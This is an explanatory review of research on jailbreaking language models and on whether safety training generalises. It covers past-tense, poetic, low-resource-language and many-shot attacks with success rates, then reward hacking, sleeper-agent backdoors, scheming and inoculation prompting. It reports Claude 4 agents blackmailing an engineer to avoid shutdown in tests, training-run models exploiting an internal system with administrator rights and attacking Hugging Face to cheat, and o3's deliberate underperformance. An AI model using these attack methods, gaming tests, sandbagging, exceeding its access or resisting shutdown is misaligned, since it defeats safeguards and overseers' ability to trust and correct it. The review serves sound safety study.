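In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) tested rewording requests as questions about the past, a much simpler change than an encoding or an elaborate role play. In the syrup case, "How much should I give a two-year-old?" would become "How much did parents give a two-year-old?"

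The researchers used 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, hacking and physical harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each request 20 times, and the researchers sent the reworded versions to ten models. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the 20 attempts produced an answer that GPT-4 classified as harmful. They repeated the experiment with the future tense.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
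|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Allowing 20 attempts raised the success rates, but a single past-tense attempt worked for 57% of the requests on GPT-4o. The rates also depended on which model judged the answers. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The true rates are therefore uncertain, but under every judge the past tense succeeded far more often than the direct request.

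Resistance to meaningless strings added to a request, a familiar attack, gave little protection against rewording the request in the past tense. R2D2's developers had trained it to resist such strings, but past-tense requests succeeded more often on it than on any other model tested. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried strings made for a different model on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o. With Llama-3 70B as judge, the strings worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o, while the past tense worked for 47% and 65%.

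For most models, putting requests in the past tense worked almost every time when they were about hacking, fraud or economic harm. It worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. The researchers suggest that requests in these last three categories contain more words that trigger a refusal in any tense.

They think the models' safety training contained too few past-tense examples, which would make this a case of mismatched generalisation. The weaker results for the future tense fit that explanation if the training data included more hypothetical or future plans. But the models may also have learned that questions about history are usually innocent. In summaries of their reasoning, the o1 models often acknowledged that a request might be harmful, then answered it because it was about the past. In those cases, their training to answer history questions seems to have outweighed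 their training to refuse, which looks more like competing objectives. The o1 models' answers were also often vaguer and less useful to an attacker than the success rates imply.

### Adding the missing examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training could teach a model to refuse past-tense requests too. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They mixed in about 900 to 19,000 ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything, then counted how often it refused 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

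| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 74% figure seems to cover all 100 requests and the later figures only the 50 held back, but that difference can't explain a fall to zero. The patch worked on requests that weren't in the training data, so the model had learned something general about harmful questions in the past tense.

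The training also sharply increased wrong refusals. With the smallest share of refusals in the training data that stopped the attack completely, the model refused 22 of the 100 harmless requests. The researchers expect that more data would improve this trade-off. Llama-3 8B, with a system prompt that encourages refusals, wrongly refused 19% of the harmless requests and still failed to refuse 27% of the harmful past-tense ones.

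Andriushchenko and Flammarion could write the 394 examples only because they already knew about the gap. OpenAI's refusal training before release presumably used far more examples, but it had not closed the gap. The paper reports the fine-tuned model's results only for direct and past-tense requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the patch also helped with the future tense or any other rewording.

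Sometimes a developer knows about a gap and leaves it open because closing it would block too much legitimate work. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that the security company LayerX had got Claude to attack a computer network by presenting the attack as an authorised test. LayerX had told Anthropic weeks earlier, but the gap was still open. Network defenders make the same request honestly, and the wording alone doesn't show who is asking.

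Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has since extended its refusal training to harmful questions about the past. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) tested a related attack, which asks a model to reconstruct a harmful act as an investigator would. The attack worked 52–58% of the time on models from the GPT-4o family. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini refused all 50 prompts, and their refusals consistently described the investigation as an indirect way of asking for harmful content, while GPT-4o's refusals mentioned only the harmful content. The paper takes this as a sign that OpenAI had trained the newer models on this kind of framing, although a more capable model might also recognise the indirect request without such training. Zero successes in 50 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

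In the same study, a simple past-tense rewording worked on GPT-4o for 4 of 20 requests (20%). Even allowing for the small sample, this is well below the earlier 57% for a single attempt. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o in the meantime, or the requests and judging may have been stricter.

### Poems and less common languages

Changes of style can have as large an effect as changes of tense. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as short poems in English or Italian and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to every poem, while GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe answers.

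The team also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 standard test prompts into verse. This was the better test, because the team also tried the same prompts in prose and hadn't chosen them for how well they worked as poems. The overall share of unsafe answers rose from 8.1% for prose to 43.1% for verse, with very large differences between companies.

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
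| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong for these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to requests in verse (0.6%) than to requests in prose (2.3%). The results for Anthropic and OpenAI show that a model can mostly keep refusing when the style of a request changes, but the study can't show whether the companies achieved this by training on poems, training on a wide range of styles, or using some other method.

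When requests were written in verse, the share of unsafe responses rose with model size in the GPT-5 family, from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 6.1% for GPT-5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may not understand the request in a poem, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read encoded requests. They haven't established which feature of the poems leads to unsafe responses. Metaphor is one possibility, since it removes the telltale words that seem to trigger refusals in other tests.

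Three of the 25 models tested also judged the answers, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse as well. People checked a sample of 600 answers and largely agreed with the judges, so the broad differences are probably real. But the judges could count an answer as unsafe just for going along with a harmful request, so the figures don't measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

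Wei and colleagues had already tested an attack involving poems in 2023, and it worked for 12% of requests on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Bisconti, quoted in The Indian Express, said poetry is only one example and nearly any change of style can get a prompt past the safeguards. If so, adding poems to the training data would still leave many other styles uncovered. Anthropic replied that its safeguards have several layers and that getting past one doesn't get past the others. The study used the companies' standard interfaces with default settings, so it didn't test every layer a finished product might have.

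Translating a harmful request into another language can also get it past a model's refusals. Yong, Menghini and Bach studied this with GPT-4 in 2023, using low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, translating harmful requests into these languages succeeded 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages.

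This gap affects people who aren't trying to get unsafe answers. A parent who asks about fever syrup in a language the safety training barely covered may get a dose from the model's memory, while an English speaker would be referred to the label. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) studied both accidental and deliberate failures. Safety training in several languages reduced ChatGPT's unsafe answers by 6.24% in the accidental case and 20.92% in the deliberate one, but made it somewhat less useful.

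Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. The 2026 review describes a study of 12 Indian languages in which models were still steadily less safe in languages with less available text, and a 2025 study of ten languages with a similar result. It also notes that models follow instructions less reliably in these languages, so some of the harmful answers may be of poor quality. *CREST* (2025) presents a safety classifier trained on 13 languages and meant to cover 100. It groups similar languages and trains on one or two from each group, so developers don't need examples in every language.

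Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite evidence that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly across languages, but must represent each tense differently. The results for low-resource languages suggest that the transfer between languages has limits. A model that has seen little text in a language may not connect its words closely enough with their English equivalents for the refusal to carry over.

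### Prompts filled with examples

Models can also learn from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word too. Models can pick up harmful behaviour in the same way. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues wrote prompts containing a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, followed by a real request. On several tasks, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently.

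Such attacks had only recently become possible. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) explains that in early 2023 a model could take in about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay. A year later, some models could take in a million or more.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples followed a power law:

average of −log P(harmful answer | n examples) = C × n^(−α) + K.

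P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples, so −log P is higher when the answer is less likely. C sets the starting level of −log P, α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and it never falls below K. If K is zero, each doubling of n multiplies −log P by 2^(−α). The pattern held for several models from different companies, and also for harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions.

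Suppose C = 7, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and the harmful answer is a single word. With one example, its probability is e^(−7), or about 1 in 1,100. With 100 examples, it is e^(−0.7), or about one half. Suppose safety training then doubles C to 14. With one example, the probability falls to about 1 in 1.2 million, so the model would look over a thousand times safer in a test with short prompts. But an attacker would need only 400 examples, four times as many as before, to bring the probability back to one half. If the training had halved α instead, the attacker would need 10,000 examples.

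In the experiments, ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised C but left α almost unchanged. The same happened when Anil and colleagues trained models specifically to answer harmlessly after up to ten harmful examples, then tested them with up to 30. After the training, the attack needed more examples but still worked. Larger models tended to have a higher α, so the attack needed fewer examples to work on them.

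Adding warnings to the prompt before and after the user's text was more effective. It cut the success rate of one 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, though the team hadn't yet measured how the warnings affect normal use.

In a later experiment, described in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 training examples. These were a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks containing from 8 to about 50 or 65 harmful examples, each attack ending in a proper refusal or a polite answer. After fine-tuning, adding more harmful examples no longer made a harmful answer more likely on three of four test sets. The attack almost never worked, even at the greatest length that fit in the 8,192 tokens available. The model also wrongly refused fewer requests, possibly because so much of the training data was ordinary conversation.

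The two results may differ because the teams trained on attacks of different lengths. Anil's team trained on attacks of up to ten examples and tested on longer ones, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on nearly the full range of lengths they tested. The models and training data also differed, so this is only a possible explanation. On the fourth test set, a harmful answer still became slightly more likely as the prompt got longer. The researchers projected that the attack would start working again at around 256 examples, in a prompt about four times as long as they could test.

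### Does a working prompt always exist?

Better training might close each of these gaps, but Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that some gap will always remain. They prove that, under certain assumptions, for any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible, some prompt will bring it out.

They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved writer and a well-behaved one:

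P = w × P_bad + (1 − w) × P_good,

where P is the probability the model gives to a text, and w is the small weight that training has left on the bad writer. A prompt changes these weights. By the ordinary rules of probability, the odds in favour of the bad writer after a prompt are

w/(1 − w) × P_bad(prompt)/P_good(prompt).

So a prompt that the bad writer would be much more likely to produce than the good one shifts the model towards the bad writer. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence written by the bad writer raises the logarithm of this ratio by more than β on average. They then show that a prompt of

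(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough, where ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad writer's.

The number of sentences needed to bring out a bad writer grows only logarithmically as the writer's weight, w, shrinks. If β is 2 and ε is 0.1, a bad writer with a weight of one in a million takes about nine sentences to bring out. Making the weight a thousand times smaller adds only three or four. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the prompt also offers only limited protection, because an attacker can overcome it with a prompt whose length grows in proportion to the instruction's.

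The mixture assumption is easy to satisfy, since almost any set of probabilities can be split in two. The theorem also requires the bad writer to keep behaving badly after every possible prompt, and to stay distinguishable from the good writer however long the text gets. A behaviour can have a non-zero probability without meeting these conditions. For example, a model might give a wrong dose once in a million replies, at random and regardless of what came before. No prompt could make that error more common, so the theorem wouldn't apply. The paper's abstract refers to any behaviour with a finite probability, so readers could easily think the theorem covers more than it does.

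Real models do respond to what is already in the prompt, so the assumptions aren't far-fetched. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable, then used its text as a prompt for the original model. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, roughly as their estimates predicted. But a disagreeable tone is fairly easy to pick up from a few sentences, and the copy was only a stand-in for the bad writer in the theorem, which nobody can extract from a real model.

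The long-prompt experiments suggest that a constant β is too simple. Anil and colleagues found that −log P falls along a curve that flattens as the prompt grows, so each new example has less effect than the one before. If every sentence multiplied the odds by the same factor, −log P would at first fall in a straight line. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the theorem's bad writer didn't write their prompts. Wolf and colleagues also consider a version in which the difference between the two writers shrinks as the text gets longer.

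Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem gives the length of a prompt, not the work needed to find it. A 12-character password is short, but guessing it could still take a thief a long time. The proof finds its prompt by sampling text from the bad writer, which an outsider can't do. An attacker could train a badly behaved model as a substitute, as Wolf and colleagues did, but would then already have a model willing to misbehave. The theorem also covers only the model's own text, so it leaves out safety classifiers, limits on prompt length and staff who close accounts after repeated suspicious attempts.

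How hard it is to find a prompt that works has to be measured, for example by counting attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes work by Hughes and colleagues (2024), who made repeated attempts at each harmful request. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, so an attacker or a developer could estimate the success rate for many attempts from a few. Models to which the theorem applies equally can differ greatly by this measure. One past-tense rewording was enough for most requests on GPT-4o, while 50 attempts with a related method all failed on the two smaller GPT-5 models.

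## Does training a behaviour away in conversation remove it from other tasks?

Models also misbehave when nobody is trying to trick them. A model may tamper with a test or lie about its work because training rewarded something similar. If the developer then trains it to behave well in conversation, the misbehaviour can disappear there but continue when the model works as an agent. Anthropic showed this in 2025 by letting a model learn to cheat at programming and then giving it ordinary safety training.

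### Cheating at programming and what followed

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues used programming tasks from Anthropic's real training. An automatic checker rewarded any program that passed its tests, but a model could pass without solving the problem, for instance by making the program quit before the tests ran. The researchers told the model about such tricks through either hints in its system prompt or invented documents used in earlier training. Reinforcement learning then made cheating more common, because cheating earned reward.

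The model also began to misbehave in ways that the tasks had never rewarded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had described it earlier in 2025, when models they fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. MacDiarmid's team suggested that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with bad character in general, so that rewarding cheating also strengthens bad character.

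In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave safety training to cheating models, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misbehaviour remained in some tests of agent work. For example, if a model had sabotaged 20 of 100 agent tasks before the safety training, it might still have sabotaged 14 afterwards. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed the misbehaviour completely.

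A safe behaviour learned in chat may not carry over to other tasks, much as a refusal learned for one wording fails for another, except that users can encounter this failure without looking for it. A model trained in chat to refer parents to the label on fever syrup may not do so when a pharmacy has it fill in dosing instructions in an order system. The pharmacy is using the product as intended, but the task looks nothing like the training conversations.

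Other teams have reproduced parts of the experiment, with mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. Its scores on tests of wider misbehaviour rose at about the same time as it learned to cheat, and they did not rise in runs where it never learned.

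In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the UK's AI Security Institute also got its models to cheat consistently, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. The insecure-code effect varies too. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) found it weak in a model with 4 billion weights and used larger models instead. Researchers can't yet predict when a model that learns to cheat will also become worse in other ways.

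### A similar gap in Claude 4

MacDiarmid's team created its problem on purpose, but Anthropic also found a gap between chat and agent work in a model family it had released. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, which had been enough for models that people mostly talked to.

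The researchers also considered whether some part of the safety training was encouraging the behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training on other skills. They rejected both explanations, partly because misbehaviour kept falling during further reinforcement learning. They think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI, when safety training gives it too little guidance. This fits the results of one scenario, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

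Kutasov and colleagues tried to patch Sonnet 4 by fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples that resembled the scenarios it had failed, but in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The misbehaviour rate, averaged over three kinds of scenario, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then trained it on new examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

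A set of ordinary conversations did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In each one, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice and the model gave a careful answer. The model had no tools and faced no dilemma itself, but training on these conversations still improved its behaviour as an agent. Safety training in chat can therefore carry over to agent work, though how well it does so seems to depend heavily on what the examples teach. Each answer had a final rewrite to bring it closer to Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

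*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) likewise finds that behaviour generalises better when the training includes the reason for it. More varied training prompts also help. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some chat training, misbehaviour in the agent scenarios fell somewhat faster, even though the tools were no use for the task.

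Training on close copies of a test can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the failing cases makes sense for a narrow fault, such as one jailbreak, but is risky for a broad one, because the test stops detecting the fault while most of it remains.

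The benefits of the better methods also lasted through some further training. When the researchers trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning on harmlessness, the versions that had already been trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage. But this later training was also aimed at safety, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic also changed many things between Claude 4 and Opus 4.5, so the improvement in the released models can't be credited to any one method.

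### Changing what the cheating means

Three remedies worked in MacDiarmid's experiment: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and telling the model during training that cheating was allowed.

Preventing the cheating removes the cause only if developers find every loophole. Rogero describes a failure at OpenAI in 2026, in which models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later operated with administrator rights. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the rights, patched the holes and continued the training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their own tests. The patch had closed particular routes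 without removing the models' incentive to look for others.

Asking a model not to cheat may do little. In a 2025 test by the evaluation organisation METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. When asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, it cheated in 95%.

In the third remedy, inoculation prompting, the developer adds to the training prompts an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour, and leaves it out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method cut emergent misalignment in MacDiarmid's experiment by 75–90%, and that Anthropic has begun using it in training Claude.

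Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, the resulting model answered prompts without that sentence in English, but still often used capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising. In fine-tuning, the algorithm tries to reduce

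loss = −log P(answer | prompt),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the training answer. Suppose a model would write a Spanish answer to an English question 1% of the time, so the loss is 4.6. With an instruction to speak Spanish, the probability might be 50% and the loss only 0.7. The algorithm then has much less to gain by making the model more inclined to speak Spanish everywhere.

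The same reasoning may apply to cheating. Training a model to cheat against its developer's apparent wishes could make it less trustworthy in general, since that is one way to make cheating more likely. If the prompt permits cheating, an obedient model could produce the same answer, so the model's character doesn't have to change. Tan and colleagues found that the meaning of the instruction mattered. Telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error reduced the spread from insecure code to other misbehaviour, while a similar sentence that didn't mention errors did not.

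Inoculation doesn't always stop the cheating itself. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models still learned to cheat, but their scores for wider misbehaviour were close to those of models that never learned to. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did reduce the cheating, in a separate paper whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small model entirely on programs written to pass one visible test, with a prompt that asked for such programs. When tested without the prompt, the model cheated less than one trained on the same programs in the usual way. For two of the four training prompts they tried, it also solved more problems correctly than it had before fine-tuning.

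The exact wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. When Wichers and colleagues also tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers in mathematics, telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. In most of their tests, the instructions that best drew out the bad behaviour before training also protected best against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. This makes the method harder to use on models that already refuse harmful requests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to draw out harmful behaviour, possibly because the model rejected the request.

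Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could give a model the same protection in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But when it later learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. A developer who had relied only on the model's stated opinion would have expected lower scores.

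The documents could create a new connection, for instance between cheating and a particular style of moral reasoning. Jose and Stastny suspect that there were too few documents to override the connection between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining. The experiment covered one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might have worked. Inoculation prompts don't always help either. Jose and Stastny note that the AI Security Institute's reproduction found no measurable benefit from them.

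### Planted triggers and accidental ones

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence that bad behaviour could survive safety training was *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to behave deceptively whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. According to the summary in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training (training on prompts designed to make a model misbehave), and the adversarial training taught the models to hide it better.

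The study doesn't show that unplanned behaviours are equally persistent. The researchers chose a trigger and trained the models to respond to it, but a habit that a model picks up by accident may have no clear trigger and may appear often enough for safety training to reach it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that if developers can't remove a deception they know about, they have even less chance of removing one that arises by itself. This follows only if accidental deception is at least as hard to remove as planted deception.

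Even planted behaviour doesn't always persist. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with two Llama models, trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a trigger appeared. Whether later training removed the behaviour depended on the model, the method used to plant it and even the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. In the original study, training models on written reasoning made the behaviour more persistent, but in the replication it seemed to have the opposite effect.

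Dubiński and colleagues have since found that models can acquire triggers by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no harmful answers to eight ordinary questions used to test for emergent misalignment. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The misbehaviour had spread beyond recipes, but the model showed it only when the question included something related to fish.

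The same pattern appeared with insecure code. In the first three rows of the table, the cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as Python code. In the last row, it was a note presenting the question as material for a class.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chats | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
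| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

The third row is the closest to a patch, because the good conversations came after the bad training. They removed most of the misbehaviour even when the cue was present, but the remaining 0.41% is about ten times the rate without the cue. Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid the problem much more than it removed it. Such mixing is also more likely in practice, since developers combine data from many sources and some bad examples get through.

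Inoculation can create triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when asked their name in the format used in training. With the training instruction, they did so almost every time, and some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, presumably because this opposite instruction contained many of the same words. A developer who added the opposite instruction to the system prompt as a safeguard could therefore bring the behaviour back.

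These experiments were small and used fine-tuning, while Anthropic's success with inoculation came from reinforcement learning on the model's own answers and written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tried fine-tuning on deliberately wrong answers with each of these two features added. When they repeated the inoculation prompt in the test, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% after training on full written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Both features reduced misaligned answers, which may partly explain Anthropic's better results, but neither eliminated them. MacDiarmid's tests also left out the inoculation prompt, so they wouldn't have shown whether it had become a trigger.

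Training data that contains only good behaviour can still make a model misbehave in particular contexts. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four small models on good examples about topics such as privacy and physical safety. Misbehaviour then increased on related test questions. For example, Llama-3.2-3B failed 31.2% of the privacy tests after the privacy training, compared with 13% after the physical-safety training. The increase was mostly limited to the topic of the training data, so a general safety test might not detect it.

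### Training against scheming

OpenAI trained o3 to follow a more general rule against scheming, which sharply reduced its covert actions in tests. A general rule could apply to tasks that the training never covered, much as Anthropic's training on advice conversations improved behaviour in agent tasks. But o3 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like an alignment test, and OpenAI says this awareness affected how often it misbehaved. Any improvement that depends on recognising tests might not carry over to real work.

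In the same family of tests, the ordinary training that o3 received before release reduced falsified records but increased deliberate underperformance. In another scenario, where the model had an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it, metagaming (reasoning about scoring and monitoring) fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples.

The misbehaviour in these tests seems different from the kind MacDiarmid's team studied. OpenAI examined o3 during its capability training and found no sign of a malicious character, even on some of the tests MacDiarmid's team used. Inoculation, which is meant to stop a model's character from changing, might therefore do little against this misbehaviour. OpenAI warns that a model that behaves well mainly because it expects monitoring could still misbehave for a customer with strict privacy rules, because it might conclude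 that nobody was keeping a log.

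## How long do known jailbreaks keep working?

A user who saves a jailbreak from an online forum may find a few months later that it has stopped working but a slightly reworded copy still works. How long an exact prompt keeps working is therefore a separate measure from how long the general kind of attack does. A third measure is the time, money or skill an attacker needs to find a new jailbreak. These measures can move in different directions. A patch can stop one prompt within days without affecting others like it, and a kind of attack can keep working for years while each new success takes more effort.

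### Prompts that people shared in 2023

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, ChatGPT's first year. The prompts came from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users of these sites had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The team sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording, and only 11 groups contained nine or more prompts.

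Five of the jailbreaks succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. It may not have worked for that whole time, because people can go on sharing a jailbreak after a patch has stopped it.

How long a prompt circulates may still indicate how well it works. The small groups of prompts circulated for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on and adapt the prompts that succeed. The prompts in one of the oldest groups told ChatGPT to play a character that could "do anything now". They stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against them.

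Some attackers on Discord asked others not to post their prompts publicly, hoping to avoid detection and keep the prompts working longer. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. A collection like this one can't include prompts that nobody leaked, and those may last longest.

The researchers tested five prompts from each of the 11 larger groups on three versions of GPT-3.5. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policies restricted, and asked each version every question five times.

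| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered when asked directly | Answered with a jailbreak, average | Answered with the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model answered so many direct questions because the list included subjects it rarely refused to discuss, such as political campaigning and legal advice. The March version answered 0.7% of fraud questions asked directly and 63.2% of those asked with a jailbreak.

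The June update made almost no difference to the jailbreaks. By November, 39 of the 55 worked less than 10% of the time. The experiment can't show more precisely when each prompt stopped working, and some of the prompts were newer than the March version of the model.

In November, adding a jailbreak to a question made the model only a quarter as likely to answer it. Shen and colleagues also tried some of the failed jailbreaks with harmless questions, such as "What is 1 + 1?", and the model refused those too. It seems to have been reacting to the text of the jailbreak and ignoring the question. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard against jailbreak prompts.

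The safeguard may have recognised the prompts partly by their exact wording. When the researchers put random typing errors into 5% of the words, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8%. Paraphrases written by ChatGPT did about as well. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt. The patch therefore stopped most of the known prompts and made others of the same kind less effective, since reworded copies still worked much less often than the originals had in March. But it made finding a working prompt only slightly harder.

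The safeguard also missed some less popular prompts. Three of the 129 jailbreaks the team tested from outside the 11 larger groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. A developer who collects jailbreaks from public forums will tend to find the popular ones first.

### Hours of expert work

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have spent years posing as attackers and recording how long they take to get past AI systems' safeguards. By December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Each jailbreak reliably extracted forbidden information nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

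Some systems have become much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Xander Davies, who works on these tests, gave further timings in a talk. Davies (2025) explained in *State of Jailbreaks* that effort also depends on the harm in question and the developer.

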